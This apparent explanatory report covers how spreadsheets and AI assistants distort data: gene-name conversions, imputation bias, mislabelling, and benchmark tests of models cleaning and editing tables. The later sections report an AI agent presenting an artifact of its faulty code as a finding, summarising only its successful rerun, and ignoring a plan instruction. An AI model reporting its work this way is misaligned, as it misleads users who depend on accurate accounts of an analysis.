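Ziemann and colleagues found errors in 987 files from 704 papers, and 166 of the files contained nothing else from which to infer the original gene names. The problem had been publicly known since 2004, yet the number of affected papers had grown by about 15% a year over the previous five years, far faster than the total number of papers published. In some files the dates were in the first few lines, where anyone who opened the file would have seen them.

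The follow-up study, *Gene name errors*, covered papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 (30.9%) of the 11,117 that came with gene lists in Excel. The yearly share stayed between 28% and 33%, with no decline after the 2016 warning. The new study sampled different journals and searched for more kinds of error, so its higher overall figure doesn't mean that the problem had grown by half. One kind it added was five-digit numbers. Excel stores a date as a count of days, so 1 January 2020 is 43831, and a gene name that has become a date can turn into such a number if someone then changes the column's format. Conversions also depend on the computer's language. AGO2 had sometimes become 2 August, probably because August is "agosto" in Italian and Spanish.

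Some scientists argue that these errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions, and they may well be right, since so few genes are involved. *Gene name errors* treats them as a sign that other mistakes can also enter a large spreadsheet unnoticed. Other researchers also reuse these gene lists, and their questions may depend on the missing genes.

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which names human genes, concluded that advice about Excel's settings would never solve the problem and has since renamed the affected genes as planned. *The importance of being the HGNC* (2022) reports that 27 genes were renamed and that people with lists of tens of thousands of genes often did not know the conversion was happening. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1, MARCH1 became MARCHF1 and, according to the committee's resource paper *Genenames.org*, DEC1 became DELEC1.

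Renaming genes can't correct files that already exist, and the new names are slow to appear in new files. In a sample of journals from June 2022, *Gene Updater* found date errors in 28 of 81 files that contained gene names. *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* (2026) still describes corrupted names as common in the Gene Expression Omnibus, a large public archive of genetic data.

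### Lost zeros and swapped dates

Identifiers made of digits can be corrupted in a similar way. Excel, like pandas, drops leading zeros, and *Escape Excel* (2017), which presents a tool for protecting data from such conversions, describes how this makes database lookups fail. Long numbers can also lose their last digits. According to *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* (2026), a spreadsheet may round a blood specimen's barcode or convert it to scientific notation. Rounding can give two specimens the same number.

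Swapped dates are harder to find because a wrong date is usually still a possible date. In the Covid-19 patient database, three hospitals had entered the day first in columns meant for month-first dates. The original cleaning program corrected only entries that produced an error, such as a 25th month, which fixed about two thirds of the affected dates. When the day was 12 or lower, the swap produced no error, so 5 April became 4 May. Breger and colleagues counted 1,664 wrong dates that the program had left uncorrected.

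They found the swapped dates by looking at the dates together. Far too many fell on the 1st and 4th of a month, because the database had taken in most of its patients in January and April, and the swap had put the month in place of the day. Some patients appeared to have died before they reached hospital. The fix was to swap the day and month in every date in those columns from the three hospitals, including dates that looked correct. A formula for missing values would not have revealed this error, because no dates were missing, but any calculation of the time from admission to death would have been wrong for these patients.

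A conversion can also be repaired completely if the original record survives. *Prevalence and Patterns of Self-Reported Proton Pump Inhibitor Use* (2026), a survey of Turkish patients about a common stomach medicine, reports that a spreadsheet turned 11 answers into dates. For a patient who had ticked reasons 1, 3 and 4, the entry was "1.3.4", which the software read as 1 March 2004. The researchers recovered the three codes from the day, the month and the last digit of the year, and accepted the result only if all the codes were valid, different and in ascending order. They then compared the 11 cells with the paper questionnaires, and all matched. They also repeated the analysis with those cells treated as missing. The paper gives the number of cells, the rule and the check.

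## How do filled-in values and invented categories bias a result?

Leaving out the 300 salaries that the program couldn't use gave a company average of 54,286 instead of 60,000, but the pay gap between the offices stayed correct at 40,000. If an assistant fills in those cells instead, later calculations cover all 1,000 employees, but the answers can be worse because the software treats 300 guesses as recorded salaries.

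### One value for every empty cell

The quickest repair puts the same value in every empty cell.

| Value in the 300 empty cells | Company average | Office A | Office B | Pay gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rows left out) | 54,286 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Zero | 38,000 | 36,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Median of the recorded salaries (40,000) | 50,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Mean of the recorded salaries (54,286) | 54,286 | 41,429 | 67,143 | 25,714 |
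| Recorded average of the person's own office | 60,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Filling with the median moves the company average further from the truth than leaving the rows out does. It also halves the pay gap, because 250 people in Office B now appear to earn half their real pay. Filling with the mean removes more than a third of the pay gap, although the company average stays at 54,286. Copying a randomly chosen salary into each empty cell, without looking at the office, leaves about the same pay gap as filling with the mean, roughly 25,714.

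If every empty cell is filled with the same value, c, the company average is 38,000 + 0.3c, where 38,000 is the recorded payroll divided by all 1,000 staff and 0.3 is the share of cells that were empty. The pay gap is 4,000 + 0.4c, where 0.4 is the difference between the share of salaries missing in Office B (half) and in Office A (a tenth). No single value of c makes both results right, because the average is right when c is 73,333 and the pay gap is right only when c is 90,000, which is more than anyone in the company earns.

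The order of the steps matters too. If the program reads "80k" as 80,000 before it fills anything, only the 50 blanks in Office A remain. But the median of the 950 recorded salaries is then 80,000, so filling the blanks with it doubles those 50 people's real pay. The company average becomes 62,000 and the pay gap 36,000. Leaving the 50 people out gives an average of 61,053 and the correct pay gap. An assistant could truthfully report "I filled missing salaries with the median" for either order, although the filled value is 40,000 in one and 80,000 in the other.

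Filling each gap with the office's own average pay gives the right answer throughout the table only because everyone in an office earns the same. Where pay varies within an office, this method can still give the right averages but distort other results.

### Intervals that are too narrow

A filled column can also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose the 1,000 employees are a sample from a larger workforce, and the user asks for a 95% confidence interval around the average. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true average. The interval's width depends on the standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from sample to sample.

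Filling empty salary cells with the mean of the recorded salaries makes the standard error too small. If S is the sum of the squared differences between the n₁ recorded salaries and their mean, the standard error is about √S / n₁. The filled values leave S unchanged because each equals the mean, but the software now counts all n records and reports about √S / n. This multiplies the standard error by n₁/n, the share of salaries that were recorded.

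In the staff list that share is 0.7. The reported standard error falls from 725 to 507, so the interval around 54,286 shrinks from ±1,421 to ±994, making it 30% too narrow. If half the salaries were missing, the interval would be half as wide as it should be. As a result, a difference that chance could easily explain may look like a firm finding.

### Best guesses make the data too tidy

A more sophisticated method predicts each missing value from the other columns, for example by estimating a salary from the person's office, age and job. When values are missing at random, these predictions can give the right average. They still vary less than real values, because two people with the same office, age and job get the same estimate.

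Van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, measured the effect on artificial data, where the true values are known. Two predictors determined an outcome fairly closely in one population of a million records and had only a weak influence on it in another. Van Buuren drew 200 samples of 1,000 records, deleted half of the outcomes in each, and filled the gaps in two ways. One method used a regression's best guess, and the other added random noise to that guess, about as large as the regression's typical error. The results below are for the weak influence, with values missing completely at random.

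| Measure | Complete data | Best guess | Best guess plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the outcome | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Records above the true 90th percentile | 10.0% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Correlation with the main predictor | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| R-squared | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Mean squared error of the filled values | – | 0.40 | 0.80 |

R-squared is the share of the outcome's variation that the predictors account for. Filling gaps with a regression's best guesses raises it because those guesses lie exactly on the regression line. If half of a pay column were filled this way, a user who asked how closely pay follows age would partly be measuring the program's own rule for filling gaps. The number of very high earners would also fall by almost half, because best guesses are seldom extreme.

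Both methods got some results right, including the average outcome and the estimated effect of the main predictor on it. The distortions were milder when the predictors had a strong influence, with R-squared rising only from 0.85 to 0.92. Best guesses therefore distort results most when the other columns are weak predictors of the missing value.

The best guesses are more accurate by the usual test, though, with half the squared error of the noisy values. A best guess already misses the true value by an amount that no model could predict, and adding independent noise of the same size doubles the squared error. The noisy values are worse guesses about each person, but together they resemble the real data much more closely.

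Van Buuren found the same pattern in widely used software. In the weak-influence data, missForest, which makes best guesses, had a squared error of 0.48 and overstated the correlation at 0.57. The mice package, which draws values at random, had a squared error of 0.81 but recovered the correct correlation of 0.48. Van Buuren helped develop mice, and the artificial data was simpler than most real data. But the main result doesn't depend on the package, because any method that always returns the most likely value will understate the spread.

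### Filling the gaps several times

Adding noise to the estimates restores the spread, but analysis software still counts each estimate as a recorded value. Multiple imputation deals with this by filling the table several times with different random draws. The analyst runs the same calculation on every version and combines the answers using rules Donald Rubin published in 1987.

For m versions of the table, Rubin's rules work as follows:

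1. The final estimate is the average of the m estimates.
2. The within-imputation variance, U, is the average of the m squared standard errors. It measures the ordinary uncertainty from having a sample.
3. The between-imputation variance, B, measures how much the m estimates differ from one another. It comes from the missing values.
4. The total variance is T = U + (1 + 1/m) × B, and its square root is the standard error to report.

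Suppose pay varies within each office and a program fills the gaps in the staff list five times. The five company averages are 60,100, 59,700, 60,400, 59,900 and 59,900, each with a standard error of 600. The final estimate is their mean, 60,000. The variance within each table (U) is 600 squared, or 360,000, and the variance between the five averages (B) is 70,000, so the total variance (T) is 360,000 + 1.2 × 70,000 = 444,000. The standard error is therefore 666, compared with 600 from any one of the five tables alone.

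Proper multiple imputation also accounts for uncertainty in the prediction model, because a regression fitted to a few hundred people isn't exact. One common method, predictive mean matching, finds people with similar predicted values and copies the recorded value of one of them, so every filled-in salary is one that somebody in the data earns.

Standard multiple imputation assumes that values are missing at random. If the best-paid people in each office had withheld their salaries, the filled-in salaries in all five tables would be too low in the same way, and B wouldn't reflect the error. Leaving out incomplete records is sometimes better, as the previous section explained. Multiple imputation also requires several tables or a record of which cells are estimates, so an assistant that returns one table without marking the filled cells discards the information that B measures.

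### Language models as imputers

An assistant can also fill empty cells directly with its language model. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) describes the basic method as giving the model an incomplete table as text and prompting it to "hallucinate the blanks". The guesses can be good, since a model may have learned, for example, what a nurse of a certain age usually earns.

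*Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with six other methods by deleting up to 20% of the values and measuring how far the filled values were from the originals. On 20 or so well-known public datasets, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet beat all the classical methods. With 10% of values missing completely at random, their typical error was about 17% of a column's range, compared with 21% for the classical method mice.

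This advantage may depend partly on what was in the models' training data. Mangussi and colleagues chose the public datasets by asking Gemini to suggest some, and the list included famous examples, such as the Iris flower measurements, that probably appear in that data. On nine artificial datasets that could not have been in the training data, mice did better when values were missing completely at random (an error of 0.169, against 0.208 for Gemini and 0.225 for Claude) or at random. A private staff list falls between the public and artificial datasets, since its values are not in the training data but columns such as "office" and "salary" have familiar meanings.

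Erol, Pezzoli and Kelahmet (2026), in *Data Language Models*, also rank the leading language models above the classical methods, but they took those figures from Mangussi and colleagues. Their only new result is for their company's model, Schema-1, which they promote in the paper and report to be even more accurate. They also score the filled values only by their distance from the originals.

How a program presents the table to the model also affects the result. Mangussi and colleagues tried several batch sizes and settled on 40 rows and 10 columns. Wider tables must then be split, so the model may never get two related columns together. On a breast cancer dataset with 31 measurements, which needed nine batches for each test, the classical methods beat every language model.

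Early versions of the prompt led some models to explain a method instead of filling the cells. Mangussi and colleagues then forbade code, long explanations and placeholders such as "NaN" or "?". This made the output easier to process, but it also stopped models from leaving a cell empty when they had no good basis for a guess. If a model failed three times to return a valid table, the program filled the gaps with column averages. This happened in about 15% of cases for GPT-4.1 Nano on the artificial data.

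### Why accurate guesses don't guarantee valid results

Researchers have to run an analysis on filled data to find out whether the filled values support correct conclusions. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) did this with American opinion surveys in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*. They took 500 people who had answered a question, deleted half of the answers, and had each method fill them in. They then estimated how strongly the answers were related to political ideology. They judged the methods by coverage, the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the value from the full data. Coverage should be about 95%.

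| Method | Missing completely at random | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete records left out | 96% | 91% | 89% |
| Multiple imputation with mice | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b with 100 examples | 91% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with 100 examples | 84% | 78% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b without examples | 76% | 65% | 78% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B without examples | 64% | 60% | 68% |

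With 100 examples from similar respondents who had answered the question, gpt-oss-120b typically came about as close to the correct relationship as mice did, but its intervals were 16% to 27% narrower and missed the correct value more often. It also took about 15 minutes per run, while mice took a few seconds. Leaving out the incomplete records did at least as well on coverage as either language model.

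Coverage can be low because the intervals are too narrow for the amount of random variation or because they are centred on the wrong value. Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the test 100 times for two questions using Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that the intervals were centred on the wrong value. One question asked how being ambitious affects a woman's chances of a top business job. With values missing completely at random, the estimates varied by about 0.05 from run to run, so an interval about 0.2 wide was reasonable. But the estimates were off by 0.14 on average, and only 19% of the intervals contained the correct value, compared with 93% for mice.

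On the other question, about how often people see altered videos, the same model reached 96% coverage. Holtdirk and colleagues chose these two questions because the model did badly on one and well on the other, so the finding that bias is the cause rests on a small test of one model. The wider results do show that coverage depends on the topic. It fell as low as 50% for Qwen and 76% for gpt-oss on some surveys, and was lowest on race in America and on gender and leadership. For mice it never fell below 86% on the 14 main surveys. A user can't tell from a filled column whether the model handles its topic well.

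Other results show why an accuracy score can lead to the wrong choice of method. A version of mice based on decision trees was best or nearly best at guessing individual answers, yet its coverage was only 73% to 85%. TabPFN, a model trained specifically for tables, reached 42% coverage in a preliminary test when it always chose the most likely answer, and 90% when it drew answers according to their probabilities. For the larger of the two language models tested in this way, the most successful prompt also asked for a probability for each answer, and the program then drew from those probabilities.

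Asking a model the same question several times may not reveal its uncertainty. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, asked GPT-4o mini factual questions ten times each, with and without the passage that contained the answer. In 41 of 400 cases, the model was right with the passage but gave the same wrong answer nearly every time without it. One question asked what AFC stands for in a passage about American football, and without the passage the model kept answering with versions of "Asian Football Confederation". If a model filled a salary column five times with the same wrong values, B, the variance between the estimates from the five filled datasets, would be zero, and Rubin's rules would add no uncertainty for the missing data.

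### How wrong labels shrink a difference

Invented labels cause a related problem. Suppose the user wants to know what share of each office deals with customers. No column records this, so the assistant uses the staff list's free-text job descriptions to label each person "customer-facing" or "other". The assistant's sensitivity is the share of customer-facing people it labels correctly, and its specificity is the share of other people it labels correctly.

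If p is the true share of customer-facing people in an office, the labelled share consists of the ones the assistant found plus the others it labelled by mistake:

labelled share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives:

labelled share = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When the error rates are the same in both offices, the first term cancels in a comparison between them:

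labelled difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose half of Office B and a fifth of Office A deal with customers, a difference of 30 percentage points. If the assistant correctly labels 90% of the people who deal with customers (a sensitivity of 0.9) and 80% of those who don't (a specificity of 0.8), the labelled shares are 55% and 34%. These error rates multiply the true difference by 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, so the measured difference is only 21 points even though most labels are correct.

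The same formula applies to filling gaps with the most common category, such as filling the 40% of weather entries missing from the road collision data with "Clear". Every clear day ends up as "Clear", so the sensitivity is 1. If the entries are missing completely at random, 40% of the other days also become "Clear", so the specificity is 0.6. Any difference in weather between two groups of collisions therefore shrinks by 40%.

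Anyone who knows a model's error rates can correct for the bias they cause. In an example from *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), a model identified members of the public among the speakers at city council meetings. Its sensitivity plus specificity, minus one, was 0.719. The share of speakers it labeled as public differed by 14.9 percentage points between the periods before and after Covid-19, and dividing by 0.719 gave a corrected difference of 20.7 points.

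When a category is rare, even a small error rate among the many records outside it can produce more false labels than the category has true members. If 1% of staff are first-aiders, labelling with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 will mark almost 6% of staff as first-aiders. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that correcting for the error rates removes this bias when those rates are known. If errors are more common in some kinds of record than others, rates estimated from a convenient test set can be wrong for the data being labelled, and so can the correction.

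### When the errors differ between groups

Wrong labels usually shrink the difference between two groups when the error rates are the same in both, but unequal error rates can create a difference or reverse one. Suppose 30% of the staff in each of two offices deal with customers, and the assistant correctly labels 90% of them in both. Office A's job descriptions are detailed, so the assistant wrongly labels only 5% of the other staff as customer-facing (a specificity of 0.95). Office B's are vague, and the assistant wrongly labels 20% (a specificity of 0.8). The labelled shares are then 30.5% in Office A and 41% in Office B, a false difference of 10.5 percentage points. If the true share in Office B were 20%, its labelled share would be 34%, which is still higher than Office A's.

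Errors can also depend on the outcome the user wants to compare. For example, a company might have 200 managers, half earning 70,000 and half 90,000, and 800 other staff who earn 50,000. Managers earn 30,000 more on average. If the assistant labels only the 100 lower-paid managers as managers, their average is 70,000 and everyone else's is 54,444, so the difference falls to 15,556. If it had missed 100 managers at random, the difference would have been about 26,667. In both cases everyone labelled a manager is a manager, so a spot check of those labels would find no mistakes.

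*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports a real case in LinkedIn data. The people whose labels the language model missed were better paid, and these misses accounted for all of the bias in the estimated effect on pay. The paper recommends checking how many true members of a category the model finds in each group, and which ones it misses, instead of only whether its positive labels are correct. As with dropped rows, a larger sample doesn't remove the bias.

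Model-assigned labels can still be the best ones available. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compared ways of inferring voters' race when estimating racial gaps. An older statistical method systematically misclassified people and shrank the estimated gaps towards zero. A language model's labels gave results closer to the truth for outcomes related to where people live, but for party registration, a method designed for that kind of outcome was more accurate. These comparisons required the voters' true race, and a user who asks an assistant to create a category usually doesn't have the true values.

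### Categories that nobody defined

Whether a label is wrong depends on how the category is defined. If the user doesn't define the categories, the assistant has to, and a different definition would give different counts. For example, if an assistant splits 40 caretakers evenly between "Facilities" and "Maintenance", a table of departments will show two teams of 20 where the company may have one team of 40.

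Comparing a model's labels with human judgement may not reveal a faulty definition. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) simulates people and a language model labelling events with an incomplete definition of "protest" that doesn't tell them to exclude violent events, so both count violent events as protests. Comparing their labels would reveal the model's additional random mistakes but not the mistake they share.

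A model given a fixed list of categories may still return a label that isn't on it. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026) describes a system for labelling personal information in web traffic that checks every label against the permitted list. It replaces an invalid label with the most similar permitted one if the two are similar enough, and otherwise rejects it or asks the model again. This repairs small differences in wording, but the replacement can be wrong, and afterwards the entry looks like any other. A rejected label may become a missing value. Both changes are silent if the assistant doesn't report them.

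In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues studied how often model-assigned labels lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with human labels and once with the models' labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

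The strongest models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that they did, or reversed its direction. Missed differences were the most common error, as the shrinking formula would suggest. Even when both sets of labels showed a difference in the same direction, its estimated size was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

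Results close to the threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable, with error rates near 70%, partly because a tiny change in the data can move a borderline result across the threshold. Errors also occurred on clear-cut tasks. Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts on which human labellers disagreed, and the risk was no lower for tasks where people usually agreed. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that their analysis could explain, so careful instructions alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

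When researchers used only 100 human labels, about 10% of the nonexistent differences appeared significant, compared with 30% to 40% when they combined human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections brought false findings down to the expected rate, but raised the share of real differences that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points. Users can choose between these risks only if they know that a model assigned the labels.

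## What have tests of AI assistants on messy data found?

Researchers test AI assistants by planting faults in data that has a known correct answer and checking whether the assistant still gets that answer. In other tests, they give the assistant clean data and check the returned data for damage.

### Planted faults with one right answer

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, built a large set of test problems at Google. Data scientists chose 27 public tables on subjects such as health, education and business, made sure the tables were clean, and wrote 53 questions about them, such as the average taxi fare per mile. Experts then wrote programs that add five kinds of fault:

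- missing values, such as a taxi ride with no distance
- placeholders and obvious mistakes, such as a fare of -1 or an entry that reads "TEST"
- outliers, such as a resting heart rate of 220
- mixed formats, such as "22 lbs" in one row and "22 pounds" in another
- contradictions, such as a ride that ends before it starts.

Each fault affects at most 10% of the rows, but ignoring it always makes the answer wrong. The assistant should work out the right value from other cells where it can, as when someone's body mass index is missing but the table gives their height and weight. Otherwise it should leave the row out.

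By varying the kind of fault and the size of the table, the team produced 2,980 test problems. They compared the models on 313 of these, with tables of ten columns and about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Each model tried the problems twice, once by reading the table and answering directly, and once with the option of writing and running Python code. The instructions told the models to watch for all five kinds of fault. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models when they could run code:

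| Model | Clean table | Missing values | Placeholders | Outliers | Mixed formats | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 51 | 55 | 83 | 79 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 74 | 55 | 65 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 38 | 42 | 60 | 74 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 40 | 47 | 65 | 64 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75 | 21 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 14 |

OpenAI's o4-mini answered every question correctly on clean tables, but only about half when values were missing and 41% when entries contradicted each other. Accuracy on clean tables did not reliably predict accuracy on messy ones. GPT-4.1 was almost perfect on clean tables but got 38% with missing values, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower on clean tables but its accuracy fell much less. The "80k" entries in the staff list would count as mixed formats. The stronger models handled these fairly well, though even o4-mini got about one in five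 of those problems wrong.

Running code helped most with large tables. When the models answered directly, they tended to write out their work row by row, and their accuracy fell almost to zero once a table reached 16,000 tokens. Table size had little effect on accuracy when they used code.

Assistants may do better or worse in ordinary use than in these tests. They may do worse because a user who asks for an average seldom adds a warning about five kinds of fault. They may do better because Gu and colleagues encouraged the data scientists to think of problems that leading models find hard. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them. The scoring covers only the final answer, so a wrong number gets the same score whether the model overlooked the fault, deleted too many rows or filled a gap with a bad estimate.

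### Deleting a row is easier than repairing it

Gu and colleagues also compared problems where the correct treatment was to drop a row with problems where the model had to work out a value. Using code, o4-mini solved 68% of the row-dropping problems and 45% of the others. DeepSeek-R1 solved 67% and 31%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 62% and 56%. The smaller o3-mini did about equally badly on both, with 37% and 36%. When the models answered without code, their results showed no consistent difference between the two types of problem.

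A likely reason is that deletion is easy to code. One `dropna` command removes every incomplete row, whereas working out a missing value requires the model to identify which other columns contain the answer. When Gu and colleagues read through the runs, they found models applying generic routines, such as dropping rows with missing data, without necessarily identifying what was wrong. Such a routine gets full marks when deletion is right, but otherwise it discards a record that the model could have repaired.

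In *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025) had AI agents clean three popular public datasets, covering Titanic passengers (408 rows), meat consumption by country (9,160 rows) and hotel bookings (100,000 rows). They planted errors in the data used to train a prediction program, then asked GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to repair the data so that the program would make better predictions on a clean test set. The agents could run code and submit repaired versions as often as their budget allowed, and they received a new score after each submission. Each model tried each dataset six times.

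The agents could find impossible values and outliers, and correct an entry when other cells in the same row showed what was wrong. They made the most progress on the Titanic data, where half of the women who survived were listed as men even though their names included "Miss" or "Mrs".

The agents struggled to find faults that showed only when comparing many rows. In the hotel data, Bendinelli and colleagues added ten days to the time between booking and arrival for every booking in 2016, and no model noticed. Each entry looked reasonable on its own, and the jump showed only when 2016 was compared with other years. The agents usually started with summary statistics, the first few rows, and counts of blank and negative values, and they rarely went further. About 85% of the code o3-mini ran was for producing new versions of the dataset.

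Two data scientists who had an hour for each dataset did not improve the hotel score, while the models improved it by less than 1%. Part of the difficulty came from the limit on how much text an agent could process. With a limit ten times as high, Gemini 2.0 Flash improved the score by 1.9% instead of 0.08%.

These results seem to conflict with RADAR, where contradictions between entries were the hardest fault for most of the models, but the two tests reward different things. RADAR requires an exact answer, so finding most of the contradictions isn't enough, whereas Bendinelli's agents gained from partial repairs and had a score to guide them. Some of RADAR's contradictions also involve several rows, such as a runner's rank that doesn't fit the finishing times. Users cleaning their own files normally have neither a known answer nor a score.

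### Repairs with no basis in the data

Assistants sometimes found a fault but corrected it badly. Bendinelli and colleagues had raised the figures for fish consumption in eleven landlocked countries to implausible levels. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected that fish consumption in landlocked countries seemed too high and wrote code that multiplied the high values by 0.3, a factor that nothing in the data supported. The model also wrote its own list of six countries to correct. Only two of them, Afghanistan and Nepal, were among the eleven, so that step left the other nine countries' figures wrong.

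In the hotel data, agents invented a category for missing values. Bendinelli and colleagues had blanked 70% of the country entries for guests from Portugal in 2016 and 2017. In all but one run, which used GPT-4o, the agents filled the gaps with a new category, "Other", instead of restoring Portugal. Because only Portuguese entries had been removed, the values were missing not at random, and a count of guests by country would miss 70% of the Portuguese guests in those two years. The 2015 data offered a clue, since Portugal was the most common country that year. Even a label such as "Unknown" would have been better, because "Other" suggests that the guest came from a country not listed.

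Bendinelli and colleagues found that telling the agents which columns contained errors usually helped, but it sometimes led an agent to make a harmful change to a column it would otherwise have left alone.

### Records lost from data that was already clean

An assistant can also lose records when the entries have no errors. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) describes a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on records, already cleaned by hand, of 7,802 eyes treated for a retinal disease at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The hospital's researchers had published their analysis of these records and the program they used, so every result could be checked against theirs.

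The researchers ran Claude 27 times across three versions of the product: Chat, which is conversational; Code, which writes and runs programs on the user's computer; and Cowork, which works most independently. In nine runs, Claude only had to propose research questions. In another nine, it wrote and carried out its own analysis plan, and in the last nine it followed a plan the researchers supplied.

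One analysis measured how long an eye took to reach good vision, and the reference included 5,978 eyes. When Claude wrote its own plan, all six Chat and Code runs and one of the three Cowork runs included only 5,794. The code left out the other 184 because it used a strict inequality, the equivalent of writing "more than" instead of "at least", which excluded eyes exactly on the limit.

Losing the 184 eyes, about 3% of the group, did little harm in this case. The median time to good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, and the estimated effect of an eye's starting vision was almost the same with or without those eyes. But nobody could have known that without the reference, and another boundary might exclude the patients who differ most from the rest. Repeating the analysis would not have revealed the loss, because six runs in independent sessions agreed on the same wrong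 count of 5,794.

Using the inclusion rules in the supplied plan, seven of the eight completed runs selected the right 5,978 eyes. The plan also included an instruction, with the reason, to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model, but Claude often included it anyway. In four of the eight runs, the estimated effect of starting vision was 12% to 15% below the reference. This was a mistake in the analysis and didn't change the data, but it shows that code may not follow a correct plan.

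One run with the supplied plan also restructured the data wrongly. The analysis divides each eye's follow-up into intervals, with one row per interval, which gives 35,949 rows in the reference. Claude used Python instead of R and produced 83,088 rows. The extra rows inflated the concordance, which measures how well a model predicts which eyes will reach the outcome sooner (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). The concordance was 0.867, compared with 0.749 in the reference, so the faulty analysis looked better than the correct one. The researchers concluded that the error was undetectable from the model's output alone, and they recommend checking the row count in the log. Claude also reported that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time. It called this paradoxical and presented it as a finding, although the faulty code had produced it.

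In a run without a supplied plan, Claude's first program treated the vision scores as categories instead of numbers and crashed. Claude corrected the program and reran it, and its summary described only the second attempt.

The lost eyes and the extra rows came from excluding and restructuring data, and tidier data would not have prevented them. They were unrelated to the failed conversions that removed 250 salaries from the staff list. The test covered one model and one dataset, so it can't show how common such errors are elsewhere.

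### What repeated editing does to a ledger

People often return to a file with one request after another, and any damage from an early edit carries over into later ones. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this damage by giving models pairs of instructions that cancel each other out. For example, a model had to split a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect assistant would return the original ledger.

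Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on files from 52 professional fields, including accounting, spreadsheets, recipes and music notation. Each test consisted of ten pairs of instructions, or 20 edits, each made in a new session. A program then compared the content of the final file with the original. A score of 100% meant that all of the content was intact, and harmless differences, such as writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms, did not lower the score.

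Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97% after two edits and 81% after 20. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 94% to 73%, and GPT-5.4 fell from 94% to about 72%. The average for all 19 models after 20 edits was roughly 50%.

Tables and ledgers were far from the worst case. Laban and colleagues found that models did better on repetitive files full of numbers than on ordinary prose. After a single pair of edits, GPT-5.2 averaged 95.6% on the group of fields that includes spreadsheets and 91.5% on the group that includes ledgers. Length mattered a great deal, however. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 edited ledgers, spreadsheets, calendars, playlists and satellite data at six different lengths, and these are its average scores for all five types of file:

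| Length of file | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97% | 91% |
| 2,000 tokens | 98% | 90% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94% | 79% |
| 6,000 tokens | 99% | 72% |
| 8,000 tokens | 94% | 67% |
| 10,000 tokens | 90% | 60% |

A staff list with 1,000 names, offices and salaries would be about as long as the longest of these files.

Most edits did little harm, but then a file would lose 10 points or more after a single pair of instructions. These large failures accounted for at least 80% of the total loss for every model. Over the 20 edits, at least one occurred in 38% of the tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55% of those with GPT-5.4. Finding no errors in the first few edits would therefore have given a user little assurance about the next one.

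The kind of damage also depended on the model. Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each file, such as ledger entries, before and after editing. Missing elements accounted for about 70% of the loss for the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the rest came from elements that were still there but wrong. A ledger edited by a stronger model is therefore more likely to have the right number of entries, so counting them is a less useful check.

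Giving the models tools for running code and editing files didn't help. GPT-5.4 scored 68% with tools, compared with about 72% without them. Code made a large difference in RADAR, but Laban and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Even with tools, the models often rewrote files directly instead of running code. The results therefore apply mainly to edits that need judgement about the text, such as sorting expenses into categories, and less to converting values or calculating averages.

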